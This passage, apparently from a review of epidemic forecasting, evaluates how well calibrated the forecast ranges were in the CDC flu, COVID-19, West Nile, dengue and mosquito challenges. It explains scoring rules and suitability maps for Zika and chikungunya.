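The forecast ranges were too narrow at every horizon, and they were almost useless in the worst weeks of the fast 2022 rise. In the 2022–23 evaluation, no model's 95% intervals contained even 90% of outcomes over the season. UMass-trends_ensemble, which combines simple time-series models, came closest at 89%. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, a mechanistic model, had the best WIS, 39% below the baseline's, but its 95% intervals contained only 78% of outcomes, so a health department using this top-ranked model would have seen outcomes fall outside the ranges more than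 four times as often as they should.

From October to January, while admissions climbed and peaked, only one model, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, kept its coverage above 80%. It relied on people's judgement. It submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation, so the evidence is thin, but it's plausible that people recognised an odd season before models fitted to earlier seasons adjusted to it.

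The 2023–24 season was more ordinary, with timing and intensity within the pre-pandemic range. CDC scored 28 models. Only UMass-flusion, which is trained jointly on several flu data sources, scored better than the ensemble, and nine of the contributed models scored worse than the baseline. The 95% intervals of nine models, including the ensemble, contained the observed value more than 90% of the time. The other models, about two thirds of the total, had intervals that were too narrow even in a moderate season. Coverage was lowest for the week ending 30 December, when admissions peaked, and the ensemble's 50% interval missed both the November rise and the January decline.

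Models also did worse against the baseline in less populous jurisdictions such as Alaska and Puerto Rico than in Texas and California. In a place with few admissions a week, chance changes the count so much that the baseline, which repeats the last value, is hard to beat. Relative WIS combines the width of the forecast ranges with penalties for misses, so we can't tell from it whether the ranges in Alaska were too narrow or too wide.

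#### Giving more weight to recent winners

CDC's ensemble treats all its models alike. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested whether it would do better to favour the models that had recently done well. They rebuilt the ensemble for three seasons, giving model $m$ the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

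Here $r_m$ is the model's relative WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks, and $\theta$ sets how much past performance counts. At $\theta=0$ every model has the same weight. At $\theta=5$, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that matches the baseline. Each week, Frutos and colleagues chose the $\theta$ that gave the best score over those same weeks, and capped any one model's weight at 30%. They computed a weighted median and a weighted mean for each of the three training periods, giving six trained ensembles a season.

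The next table gives the share of state and territory outcomes, in per cent, that fell inside each interval.

| Season | Baseline, 95% interval | Untrained ensemble, 95% interval | Six trained ensembles, 95% interval | Untrained ensemble, 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 67.8 | 81.2 | 81.5 to 88.4 | 46.3 |
| 2023–24 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 94.2 to 95.8 | 50.7 |
| 2024–25 | 77.8 | 91.4 | 93.4 to 94.9 | 61.3 |

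In all three seasons, coverage of the 95% prediction intervals was closer to 95% for every trained ensemble than for the untrained one. For the national forecast in 2022–23, however, no trained ensemble had better 95% coverage than the untrained median, and the three weighted means had weighted interval scores (WIS, where lower is better) 2.3 to 3.6 times as high as the untrained median's. No training method did best in every season. The median trained on the most recent six weeks beat the untrained ensemble in the first two seasons but did worse in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly.

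The last column shows that the untrained ensemble's 50% intervals were too wide in 2024–25, containing 61% of outcomes, while its 95% intervals were too narrow. Average coverage at one level would not reveal this. A season with many weeks that were easy to forecast and a few volatile ones could easily produce this pattern. Widening every interval by the same factor would then correct the 95% intervals but make the 50% intervals worse.

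Training is also limited by the wait for scores. Frutos and colleagues needed six weeks of scores before they could compare all the trained ensembles, and in 2022–23 much of the rise was over by then. A forecaster in a newly affected place would face the same delay and would also lack the national record CDC uses to judge which teams are good.

For 2025–26 the evidence is mostly CDC's commentary during the season. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), CDC reported that accuracy had again declined while admissions were changing rapidly. That week's ensemble, drawn from 37 forecasts, predicted 4,100 to 24,000 national admissions for the week ending 28 February. The upper end was nearly six times the lower end, for a date less than three weeks ahead. In 26 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week,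 which CDC warned could affect the forecasts. Budd (2026), in *Influenza Activity in the United States*, put the season's national peak in late December, at a level within historic norms. According to CDC's *flu forecasting* (2026), the forecasts now include emergency department visits as well as admissions.

### COVID-19, a disease nobody had forecast before

The COVID-19 hub is the best large-scale test of forecasting a new pathogen, and its results depend heavily on what the teams were forecasting.

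Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths did fairly well. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models from late April 2020 to late October 2021 in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The ensemble's weighted interval score (WIS) was 39% below the baseline's. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%, which is good for a disease that had existed in humans for less than two years.

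Most individual models were overconfident. Besides the ensemble, only two models had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes, and three models' intervals contained about a third. Another model, epiforecasts-ensemble1, had intervals that contained 87% of outcomes, but its weighted interval score, a measure of forecast error, was more than three times the baseline's.

Four-week-ahead forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week-ahead forecasts, but coverage hardly changed between those horizons for most models, so their ranges must have widened about as fast as the errors grew. The flu ensemble's ranges in 2021–23 didn't widen fast enough, and its coverage fell by six to eight points over the same horizons.

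Cramer and colleagues then looked at periods of rapid change in four waves. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in waves such as those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained 95% or more, but only because they were very wide. In general, models predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling.

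One likely cause is that most models assumed one particular course of events, although the hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour. A forecast range based on one assumption leaves out the uncertainty about that assumption, much as the French chikungunya ranges left out uncertainty about the arrival date.

#### Why CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

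CDC began posting ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases on 6 August 2020. They were meant to be more useful than death forecasts because cases are reported weeks before the deaths that follow. By November, as the first winter wave began, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the reported case counts in the states and territories. Coverage was poor again in later surges, and CDC stopped posting the forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, as the Omicron variant spread, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every forecast horizon.

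*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) later examined 9.7 million of these forecasts. At state level, seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. One model's 95% intervals contained 23% of outcomes, and no model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. Coverage was worse for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

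Lopez and colleagues used estimated reproduction numbers to classify each week in each place as rising, peak, falling or low. Coverage of the forecasts' 95% prediction intervals was highest in the low phase for nearly all teams and mostly below 95% in the other phases. It fell below 50% in the rising phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The forecasts also lagged, predicting a rise more often in peak weeks than in rising weeks.

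The baseline always predicts no change, yet it did better than most teams in the rising and falling phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute its success entirely to its wider prediction ranges. It missed the direction of change but still scored better than models that predicted a trend too confidently. This is probably the hub's most useful single result for a forecaster facing an unfamiliar situation.

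Deaths were much easier to forecast, probably because reported cases gave advance notice of them, while cases had no comparable signal of their own. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who helped run the hub, had already found the ensemble's death forecasts reliable at all horizons, unlike its forecasts of cases and hospitalizations. Lopez and colleagues point to French hospital forecasts, which also used local case reports and did well. If this explanation is right, the good record for deaths is weak evidence of how well forecasts would do in a town waiting for its first local chikungunya case. The nearest thing to an early signal there is a count of infected travellers, many of whom doctors may miss.

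### Europe and New Zealand

Forecasts in other countries have the same weakness, with some exceptions. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers the start of the second wave, from October to December 2020. The organisers fixed their evaluation plan before the first forecasts, so they couldn't pick a favourable test afterwards. Thirteen teams took part, and their forecast ranges were too narrow overall. Case forecasts beat the baseline only at short horizons.

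*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* compares volunteers' forecasts with those of a forecast hub in summer 2021. The hub ensemble's 90% intervals for cases contained 69% of outcomes, as did the intervals from volunteers who forecast cases directly. When volunteers forecast the reproduction number and a model converted it into cases, coverage was 62%. Every approach overshot the peak of 17 July and predicted far too many cases for the next three weeks. Human judgement had no advantage at that turning point, so the FluSight example may not generalize.

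RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, collects forecasts of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infection for 26 countries. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), its ensemble beat the baseline in most countries and weeks of its first two winters. Its prediction intervals were broadly reliable but tended to be too narrow, especially in some countries.

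England's forecasts for 2024–25 look better calibrated. The UK Health Security Agency pooled samples from its models, which preserved the warning in the three-model example. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) found that the agency's 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes, and usually more for flu. But flu coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

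The agency issued no forecasts over the Christmas break, when flu peaked. Kennedy and colleagues later ran the models for the missing weeks, and the models performed poorly. The agency's good average coverage therefore excludes some of the winter weeks that were hardest to forecast.

They also checked whether the forecast's most likely direction (up, down or stable) was correct, which guessing would get right about 33% of the time. For flu it was right 63% of the time for England as a whole, 59% for regions and 51% for local health boards. For COVID-19 the figures were 56%, 33% and 35%. Regional and local forecasts were less accurate than national ones even though England has unusually complete hospital data.

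Forecasts from New Zealand show that overconfidence isn't inevitable. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the 95% ranges for four weeks of daily counts contained between 97.7% and 99.6% of outcomes, depending on the disease and the measure. The researchers concluded that their model was overly cautious, which made its WIS-like score slightly worse.

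### Whether machine learning changes calibration

Comparing CDC's model categories can't settle this because the labels are too loose. FluSight's evaluation for 2021–23 put GT-FluFNP, a neural network, and InfluPaint, which generates epidemic curves with the kind of model used to generate images, under "statistical", and a random forest under "ensemble". The keyword rule for 2023–24 counts "generative" and "random forest" as signs of AI, so InfluPaint and the random forest could have changed category without changing method.

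Some results from 2022–23 show how little the label reveals about the ranges.

| Model | Method | CDC's label | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | Statistical | 0.67 | 87 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | Random forest | Ensemble | 0.82 | 84 |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | Combination including machine learning | Ensemble, AI/ML, statistical | 0.73 | 82 |
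| PSI-DICE | Mechanistic | Mechanistic | 0.70 | 80 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | Mechanistic | Mechanistic | 0.61 | 78 |
| GT-FluFNP | Neural network | Statistical | 0.81 | 75 |
| UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | Image-style generative model | Statistical | 1.05 | 75 |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | Machine learning | AI/ML | 0.98 | 61 |

Coverage for the machine-learning entries ranges from 61% to 84%, which overlaps with the mechanistic models, and the sample is too small to rank the methods. Coverage also overlaps in the COVID-19 death forecasts, with 84% for the deep-learning model GT-DeepCOVID, compared with 93% for UMass-MechBayes and 31% for UCLA-SuEIR, both mechanistic models. How a team set its forecast ranges seems to have mattered more than the type of model it used.

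Better point forecasts don't always come with better-calibrated ranges, as InfluPaint shows. Its developers revised the model after the 2022–23 season. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that it improved markedly in the two most recent seasons and that its forecasts became sharper, but its 50% intervals contained 14.8% of outcomes and its 90% intervals 52.6%.

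The best-calibrated entry for COVID-19 cases, however, was LNQ-ens1, a machine-learning ensemble. Its team combined three models with weights picked by hand each week, and it was the only entry with coverage of at least 90% at national, state and county level. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron, so its record leaves out two of the three waves in which the other forecasts failed worst. Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether its success came from one of the component models, the data or the hand-picked weights.

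*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared model types over ten seasons. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones at forecasting flu-like illness, the target up to 2019–20. In the four seasons of hospital forecasts, there was no consistent difference between model types, and CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, although the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. These comparisons use overall scores, which reward accuracy and sharpness together, so model types with similar scores could still differ in calibration.

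Properly measuring the effect of a model component would require forecasts for the same weeks from the same model with and without that component. The hubs didn't ask teams for these paired forecasts because they were set up to help health agencies in real time.

### Unfamiliar seasons in familiar places

A hub's forecasts provide less evidence about calibration than their number suggests, because forecasts for neighbouring places tend to miss together. If misses were independent, well-calibrated 95% intervals would miss in two or three of the 52 states and territories in a typical week. In the worst week of November 2022, the FluSight ensemble's intervals missed in about 37, because one national surge affected most of the country. The number of surges is therefore a better measure of the evidence than the number of forecasts, and four seasons of hospital data contain only a handful of surges.

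Those surges are a fair test of how forecast ranges behave when a season is unlike earlier ones, but a poor test of forecasting a disease's arrival. Every state had hospitals reporting flu, and its own recent counts went into the next week's forecast. COVID-19 was new, but it had already reached every state by late April 2020, when the first death forecasts that Cramer and colleagues scored were made. Teams began submitting case forecasts in July. The hub therefore tested forecasts of a new disease in places where it was already spreading, and no team had to estimate the probability that it would spread there at all.

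The COVID-19 hub's county forecasts came closest to testing performance in small, sparsely measured places. Teams could forecast all 3,143 counties, and most teams did worse relative to the baseline in smaller counties, probably because chance affects their case counts more. But even these counties had daily case counts and neighbours with longer records. CDC's mosquito-borne disease challenges are harder in this respect because many counties report no cases.

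A hub's average coverage is a poor guide to how well its forecasts would do in a place the disease has just reached. The average includes many quiet weeks, when almost any forecast range would contain the outcome. A first outbreak that takes off consists mostly of the kind of growth in which the COVID-19 case ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes. That figure is also only a rough guide, because many introductions die out.

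## Open challenges with sparse counts: West Nile virus, dengue and mosquitoes

West Nile virus reached the United States in 1999 and had spread across the country by 2004. It circulates between birds and mosquitoes, and people catch it from mosquito bites. Fewer than 1% of infected people develop neuroinvasive disease, an infection of the nervous system such as encephalitis, and about one in ten of those patients die.

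CDC held open forecasting challenges for West Nile virus in 2020 and 2022. Teams had to predict how many neuroinvasive cases each of 3,108 counties would report that year. CDC chose severe cases because doctors diagnose and report them more reliably than mild ones. The main deadline was 30 April, well before the late-summer peak. Most of the correct answers were zero. From 2005 to 2020, a county averaged 0.38 cases a year, and in an average year 88% of counties had none. Forecasters therefore mainly had to estimate small probabilities accurately, and interval coverage is a poor measure of how well they did that.

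### Scoring a forecast of zero

A forecast range of 0 to 0 cases is right in most counties in most years. Suppose a county has a 5% chance of a case each year and never has more than one. A 95% interval of 0 to 0 would contain the outcome in 95% of years, so its coverage would be perfect, even though it leaves out the possibility of a case. A forecaster who knew the true chance would give a 95% interval of 0 to 1, because the chance of a case is greater than the 2.5% that such an interval leaves above its upper end. That interval would contain the outcome every year, so the better forecast would look too wide.

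The logarithmic score uses the stated probabilities directly. If $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred in forecast $i$, the score over $n$ forecasts is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) explains that, for flu, CDC exponentiates the average score to turn it back into a probability. An average of −0.25, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of 78% on what happened. If the true chance of a case is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is $p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. This is highest when $q=p$, so the score is proper, as WIS is.

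The table compares four forecasts for the invented county. The WIS column uses the 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, that CDC requested in 2022.

| Stated chance of a case | 95% interval | Coverage | Average logarithmic score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 0 | 95% | minus infinity | 0.050 |
| 0.1% | 0 to 0 | 95% | −0.35 | 0.050 |
| 5% (true) | 0 to 1 | 100% | −0.20 | 0.044 |
| 20% | 0 to 1 | 100% | −0.29 | 0.057 |

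Coverage is the same for the 5% and 20% forecasts, although the second gives four times the risk. The logarithmic score and WIS are both best for the true 5% forecast, but they rank the wrong forecasts differently. The logarithmic score is worse for the 0.1% forecast, which understates the risk fiftyfold, than for the 20% forecast, which overstates it fourfold. WIS is worse for the 20% forecast. WIS is also the same for forecasts of 0.1% and 0%, because a chance below 1% doesn't change any of the 23 quantiles.

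The logarithmic score is slow to reveal a bad forecast for a single county. In a year without a case, a 0.1% forecast scores −0.001 and the true 5% forecast scores −0.051, so the worse forecast scores better in 19 years out of 20. The true forecast's advantage in one year with a case offsets its disadvantage in about 78 years without one. Evaluators can't wait that long, so they pool thousands of counties, although the average can hide errors in individual counties.

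### The 2020 West Nile challenge

Fifteen teams entered the first challenge. For each county, they spread their probability over 15 bins, from zero cases to more than 200. In *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge to assess skill*, Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts with the logarithmic score. They set a floor of −10 so that a team wouldn't score minus infinity if an outcome it had given zero probability occurred.

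The benchmark was a negative binomial distribution that CDC fitted to each county's own record since 2000, without data on weather, birds or mosquitoes. Only one team's final forecast scored higher, by a statistically insignificant 0.007. The ensemble averaged the teams' probabilities with those of the benchmark. Its score improved from −0.357 in April to −0.253 in July as teams updated their forecasts, but the benchmark scored higher every time.

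The organisers' choice of floor sets the maximum penalty for wrongly ruling out cases, and it could affect how forecasts rank. In the end 181 counties reported cases, so a forecast giving every county a 100% chance of zero cases would have been right in 94% of them. With the floor at −10, that forecast averages −0.58, well behind the ensemble. With a floor of −5, it would have averaged −0.29 and beaten the April ensemble, unless the softer floor also helped the ensemble a good deal.

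Holcomb and colleagues also measured calibration. They grouped the stated probabilities into tenths and calculated

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar o_k)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions, $n_k$ the number in group $k$, $\bar p_k$ their average probability and $\bar o_k$ how often they came true. Teams generally gave too much probability to cases and too little to zero. But 2020 was a quiet year, with cases in 181 counties against a median of 409, so even a forecaster with good long-run odds would have looked too pessimistic. As Holcomb and colleagues note, one year can't show whether a model is calibrated across years.

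This measure is also a poor guide to rare events. One of the best-calibrated forecasts gave each of the 15 bins a probability of 1/15. Exactly one bin always contains the outcome, so that forecast is perfectly calibrated however many cases occur. The formula also squares differences in probability, so when the true probability is 5%, a forecast of 0.1% adds only 0.0024 to the score, while a forecast of 20% adds 0.0225. A model can therefore understate a small risk fifty-fold and still look well calibrated.

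The top forecasts also separated counties with cases from counties without. Holcomb and colleagues measured this by the chance that a county with a case had received a higher probability than a county without one. That chance ranged from 50%, the same as guessing, to 87.5%. The negative binomial also did well on this measure, probably because a county's history already reflects its climate, birds and mosquitoes. Scores were worse in counties with large populations, very cold or very warm winters, or erratic case histories.

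### The 2022 round and later work

*Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* (Harp, Holcomb and colleagues, 2025) scored eight teams, mainly by WIS on logarithms of the counts. This time the ensemble came first, at 0.058, and the county negative binomial scored 0.059. The difference was statistically significant, but Harp and colleagues call it marginal, and it comes from a single season that all the counties shared. A single distribution applied to every county scored 0.088, and two teams did worse than that.

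In the 2020 round, models that included climate or demographic data tended to score better than others. In the 2022 round they tended to score worse, possibly because they had overfitted, meaning they had learned chance patterns in past data. Neither result is strong evidence of whether such data help because, as in the respiratory hubs, nobody ran the same model with and without them.

The 2022 forecasts also look far too low nationally, with the ensemble's county medians adding up to 425 cases against 826 reported, but adding medians exaggerates the error. If 100 counties each have a 40% chance of one case, every median is zero but the expected total is 40. Harp and colleagues found that underprediction made up 53% of the average model's WIS and overprediction 11%, which is partly to be expected when most medians are zero.

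Both rounds fell in years with fewer cases than the ten-year median, which favors forecasts close to zero. Neither covered 2021, the year between them, when Maricopa County, Arizona, reported 956 cases, nearly five times its previous record and more than 20 times its median.

Machine learning hasn't clearly improved on the simple method, a local negative binomial model. *Multi-Model Prediction of West Nile Virus Neuroinvasive Disease With Machine Learning* compares ten models, including a random forest and a neural network, on 2015–2021 data. Only a naive model differed significantly from the local negative binomial. Harp, Holcomb and colleagues (2026), in *A Regionally Determined Climate-Informed West Nile Virus Forecast Technique*, linked cases to climate separately in 11 regions. Scharping, in *New Method Could Improve U.S. Forecasting of West Nile Virus*, reports a 21.8% improvement over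 the historical model nationally. County forecasts, which health departments need most, still need work, and climate data may arrive too late for real-time use.

### Dengue in San Juan and Iquitos

Teams in the dengue challenge had plenty of cases but few seasons to learn from. Before the test, they had 19 seasons of data from San Juan, Puerto Rico, which had recorded up to 461 cases a week, and nine from Iquitos, Peru, which had recorded up to 116.

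In 2015 a group of US agencies asked teams to forecast the peak week of each dengue season, the number of cases in that week and the season's total. Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues (2019) describe the results in *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics*. Sixteen teams made forecasts at four-week intervals, first for four training seasons and then for four test seasons (2009–10 to 2012–13). The organisers released the test data only after teams had settled on a model, and gave them two weeks to submit. The forecasts were still retrospective, and the data had none of the reporting delays of a live epidemic.

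Many forecasts made early in the season did worse than a null forecast that gave every possible outcome the same probability, such as 1/52 for each possible peak week. Scores improved by 0.043 with each week of the season, so a forecast made 24 weeks later typically gave the true outcome nearly three times as much probability. This improvement is partly automatic, since a season's total can't be lower than the number of cases already reported. Scores fell by 0.43 for every standard deviation by which the peak was higher than usual, so the epidemics that matter most to hospitals were the hardest to forecast.

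Some teams assigned zero probability to the eventual outcome, and the organisers raised these values to 0.001 for the overall comparison. Calibration varied widely and was strongly linked to the score. The organisers' baseline was the best-calibrated model overall. It is a standard time-series model with four or five parameters that uses seasonal patterns and recent cases. Statistical models generally scored better than mechanistic ones, and models with climate data scored slightly worse than those without.

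The ensemble was the only forecast that beat the null forecast on every target. It averaged the probabilities of the 16 teams and the baseline, so if just one of the 17 forecasts gave an outcome a 34% chance, the ensemble gave it at least 2%. Its logarithmic score could therefore never trail the best forecast's by more than $\ln 17$, or 2.8, on any outcome. The 2022 West Nile ensemble instead took the median of each quantile, as FluSight's does. If five of its nine forecasts put the 97.5% quantile at zero, the ensemble's was zero too. For rare events, where most models forecast zero, averaging probabilities looks like the safer choice.

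Forecasts for San Juan scored 0.65 higher than those for Iquitos, which means they gave almost twice the probability to the true outcome. Anna Buczak, who led a team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, said in the laboratory's press release that Iquitos was harder to forecast because its record was shorter and noisier. Johansson and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the shorter record from differences in how dengue behaved in the two cities. Several types of the virus had circulated in San Juan for decades, while dengue had reached Iquitos more recently and new types kept replacing old ones there.

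Later work has also favoured ensembles. *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* covers more than 180 locations and reports that the performance of single models varied across places and times. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* likewise reports that no model consistently performed best in Brazil's 2024 dengue challenge.

### Forecasting the mosquitoes

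CDC's 2019 *Aedes* challenge was about forecasting mosquitoes rather than human cases. The two species, *Aedes aegypti* and *Aedes albopictus* (the tiger mosquito), can carry dengue, chikungunya and Zika. Jones (2019), in *CDC Announces Open Aedes Forecasting Challenge*, says that teams would forecast whether each county would collect and report each species in each month from April. The challenge covered 95 counties in eight states, each with at least two years of past data. A "no" could mean that the species was absent or that nobody had set a trap in the right place.

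Twenty teams took part, but little has been published about how well they did. *Forecasting for public health* (Johansson, 2020), a CDC conference abstract, reports that combining models gave more robust predictions than individual forecasts in every challenge. The final West Nile counts for 2020 weren't available yet, and once they were, forecasts based on a county's own history beat the ensemble. For the *Aedes* challenge, Harp and colleagues still cited the data repository and no published evaluation in 2025.

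Better evidence on calibration comes from outside the challenge. Ventura, Kummer and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the relative abundance of Aedes vector populations to enhance situational awareness*, forecast trap counts of *Aedes aegypti* in Los Angeles County, Maricopa County, Key West and Miami-Dade County. Their 90% intervals contained 83% to 92% of outcomes, depending on the area. But the model's WIS was 16% worse than a naive model's when mosquitoes were scarce, and 11% better when they were abundant. All four areas had years of trap counts, so the study tested the model in periods of low counts, not in places with little or no local data.

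### First cases in a county and in a country

These challenges came closest to testing forecasts of a disease's arrival in the 1,054 counties that had reported no neuroinvasive West Nile case from 2005 to 2021. In 2022, 13 of them (1.2%) reported their first case.

A county's own record is little help in forecasting its first case. A negative binomial fitted in the usual way to only zeros gives a first case no probability unless the modeller adds some by hand. Seventeen years without a case rule out only annual risks above about 16% at the usual 95% level, so the record can't be used to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%. The forecaster has to borrow a rate from other counties.

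Harp and colleagues scored these counties separately but published no interval coverage for them. Coverage would have shown little, because a range of 0 to 0 would have covered 98.8% of them. Three teams scored slightly better than the ensemble, but not significantly, and models that used climate, mosquito, demographic or bird data did slightly worse than those that didn't. Lower WIS is better, but counties with the fewest past years of cases had the lowest WIS mostly because so many of their counts were zero. If each of the 13 counties with cases had only one, a forecast of certain zeros would have scored about 0.009 on these counties, compared with the ensemble's average of 0.058 across the whole country.

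The 2022 format can barely represent a small risk of a first case. If the chance of a case is 1.2%, only the highest of the 23 quantiles should be above zero, and at 0.9% none should. Harp and colleagues also derived logarithmic scores from the quantiles and found a correlation of 0.93 with WIS for the ensemble, but those scores can't recover a probability that the quantiles omit. Asking teams for the chance of at least one case would fix this. Even then, one season would be a weak test of calibration, since 13 first cases are compatible with an average risk of about 0.7% to 2.1%.

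Still, forecasters could use a 1.2% rate because West Nile virus had been in the country for more than 20 years, and records from thousands of other counties showed how often the disease appears somewhere for the first time. Belgium had no such record when it reported its first human infections in 2026. ECDC and EFSA's *Surveillance of West Nile virus infections in humans and animals in Europe* (2026) lists 15 locally acquired cases there by 7 October. A forecaster that spring could have borrowed a rate from France or Germany, but only by assuming that Belgium was like them. The borrowed rate would probably also have been too low, because the virus affected a wider area of Europe in 2026 than in any earlier season.

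None of the CDC challenges tested forecasts for a disease arriving in a place with little or no local data. Dengue was already endemic in San Juan and Iquitos, and the counties in the *Aedes* challenge had trap records. *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* describes an open challenge that did, run by the US defence research agency, in which teams forecast a virus that was still spreading through the Americas.

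## Maps of where mosquito-borne viruses can spread, compared with what happened

A health agency that expects a new virus but has no local cases often starts with a suitability map, which scores how favourable each place is to the virus or to the mosquitoes that carry it. Some modellers look for places that resemble those where people have already found the virus. Others use laboratory measurements to estimate the temperatures at which mosquitoes could transmit it. Either kind of map can cover a town that has never had a case. Comparing such maps with where Zika spread in the United States and chikungunya spread in Europe can show how useful they are to such a town.

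### Maps made from past records

Zika is a relative of dengue that can cause severe birth defects when a pregnant woman catches it. It spread through the Americas after people detected it in Brazil in 2015. Carlson, Dougherty and Getz (2016), in *An Ecological Assessment of the Pandemic Threat of Zika Virus*, mapped where it might settle, in these steps:

1. They collected 60 places in the Old World where people had found the virus since 1947.
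2. They drew 1,000 random points from Eurasia, Africa and Australia to stand in for places without the virus. Modellers call these pseudo-absences, because nobody has checked that the virus is absent.
3. For every point they looked up measures of temperature, rainfall and vegetation.
4. They trained ten kinds of model to tell the 60 points from the 1,000, dropped the three that did worst, and took a weighted average of the rest.
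5. They applied that average to the climate of the Americas, which gave each place a score between 0 and 1.

The ten kinds of model included boosted regression trees and MaxEnt, which were used to make the other leading Zika maps. Boosted regression trees are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, starts with every square on the map equally likely to hold a record, then changes those probabilities only as much as needed to match the average conditions at the recorded places.

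The averaged model had an AUC of 0.993, so a random record had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random pseudo-absence. But AUC measures only ranking, and it depends on which pseudo-absences are used. Including points in a desert, for example, can raise it because they are easy to distinguish from tropical towns.

A score of 0.4 on such a map doesn't mean a 40% chance of Zika. Suppose the modellers have $n_1$ records and $n_0$ pseudo-absences. Let $f_1(x)$ be how common conditions $x$ are among the records and $f_0(x)$ how common they are among the pseudo-absences. A model that separates the two groups as well as possible gives a score $s(x)$ with

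$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}=\frac{n_1}{n_0}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

If a town's conditions are five times as common among the records as among the pseudo-absences, its score is 0.23 with 60 records and 1,000 pseudo-absences, and 0.83 with 60 of each. The score rises only because the modellers drew fewer random points as pseudo-absences.

Modellers can reweight the points to remove this effect, but a deeper problem remains. If the records are a fair sample of the places with the virus, and the random points a fair sample of all places, then by Bayes' rule

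$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}=\frac{\pi(x)}{\bar\pi}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a place with conditions $x$ has the virus and $\bar\pi$ is the share of all places that have it. The data therefore show that the town is five times as likely as an average place to have the virus, and nothing more. If 2% of all places have it, the town's probability is 10%. If 10% do, it's 50%. The 60 records would look the same in both cases, and only a survey that also found true absences could tell them apart.

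The records aren't a fair sample either. About four in five people infected with Zika have no symptoms, so whether a case is recorded depends on who was testing. While a virus is spreading, some suitable places also have no records because it hasn't reached them yet. Carlson, Dougherty and Getz tried to avoid this second problem by leaving out the American records, but then had to extrapolate from the Old World to the Americas. They warn that accuracy would probably decline if the Americas have combinations of climate conditions that the Old World doesn't. Some mapmakers use an extrapolation mask to blank out areas with unfamiliar combinations.

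Modellers also need a cut-off score to divide a map into "suitable" and "unsuitable" places. One Zika map used 0.397, the score that kept 90% of the known records inside the suitable area. A later version of Carlson's map used 0.271, the value that best separated records from pseudo-absences, and neither cut-off was based on how often outbreaks happen.

### Maps made from mosquito biology

Trait-based maps can be made without any record of where the virus has been. *Temperature-sensitive incubation, transmissibility and risk of Aedes albopictus-borne chikungunya virus in Europe* (2026), by Tegar, Brass and colleagues, presents one for chikungunya and the tiger mosquito. Tegar and Brass also worked on the forecasts for the 12 French municipalities.

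The team first collected 405 measurements from 49 laboratory studies in which researchers fed mosquitoes infected blood, kept them at a fixed temperature and checked after some days how many could transmit the virus. The share of mosquitoes that can transmit it rises over time along an S-shaped curve and levels off. The team fitted such a curve at each of seven temperatures from 18°C to 30°C, then estimated its final level and the time taken to reach half that level. That time, one measure of the incubation period inside the mosquito, was 8.7 days at 18°C and 1.7 days at 30°C.

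The difference matters because a mosquito has to outlive the incubation period to infect anyone. If 5% of mosquitoes died each day at both temperatures, about 65% would survive that long at 18°C and 92% at 30°C.

Next, the team fitted a smooth curve across the seven temperatures for each trait, and combined the results with published curves for the mosquito's life cycle:

$$R_0(T)=\sqrt{\frac{a^2\,bc\,e^{-\mu/PDR}\,EFD\;p_{EA}\;MDR}{N\,r\,\mu^3}}$$

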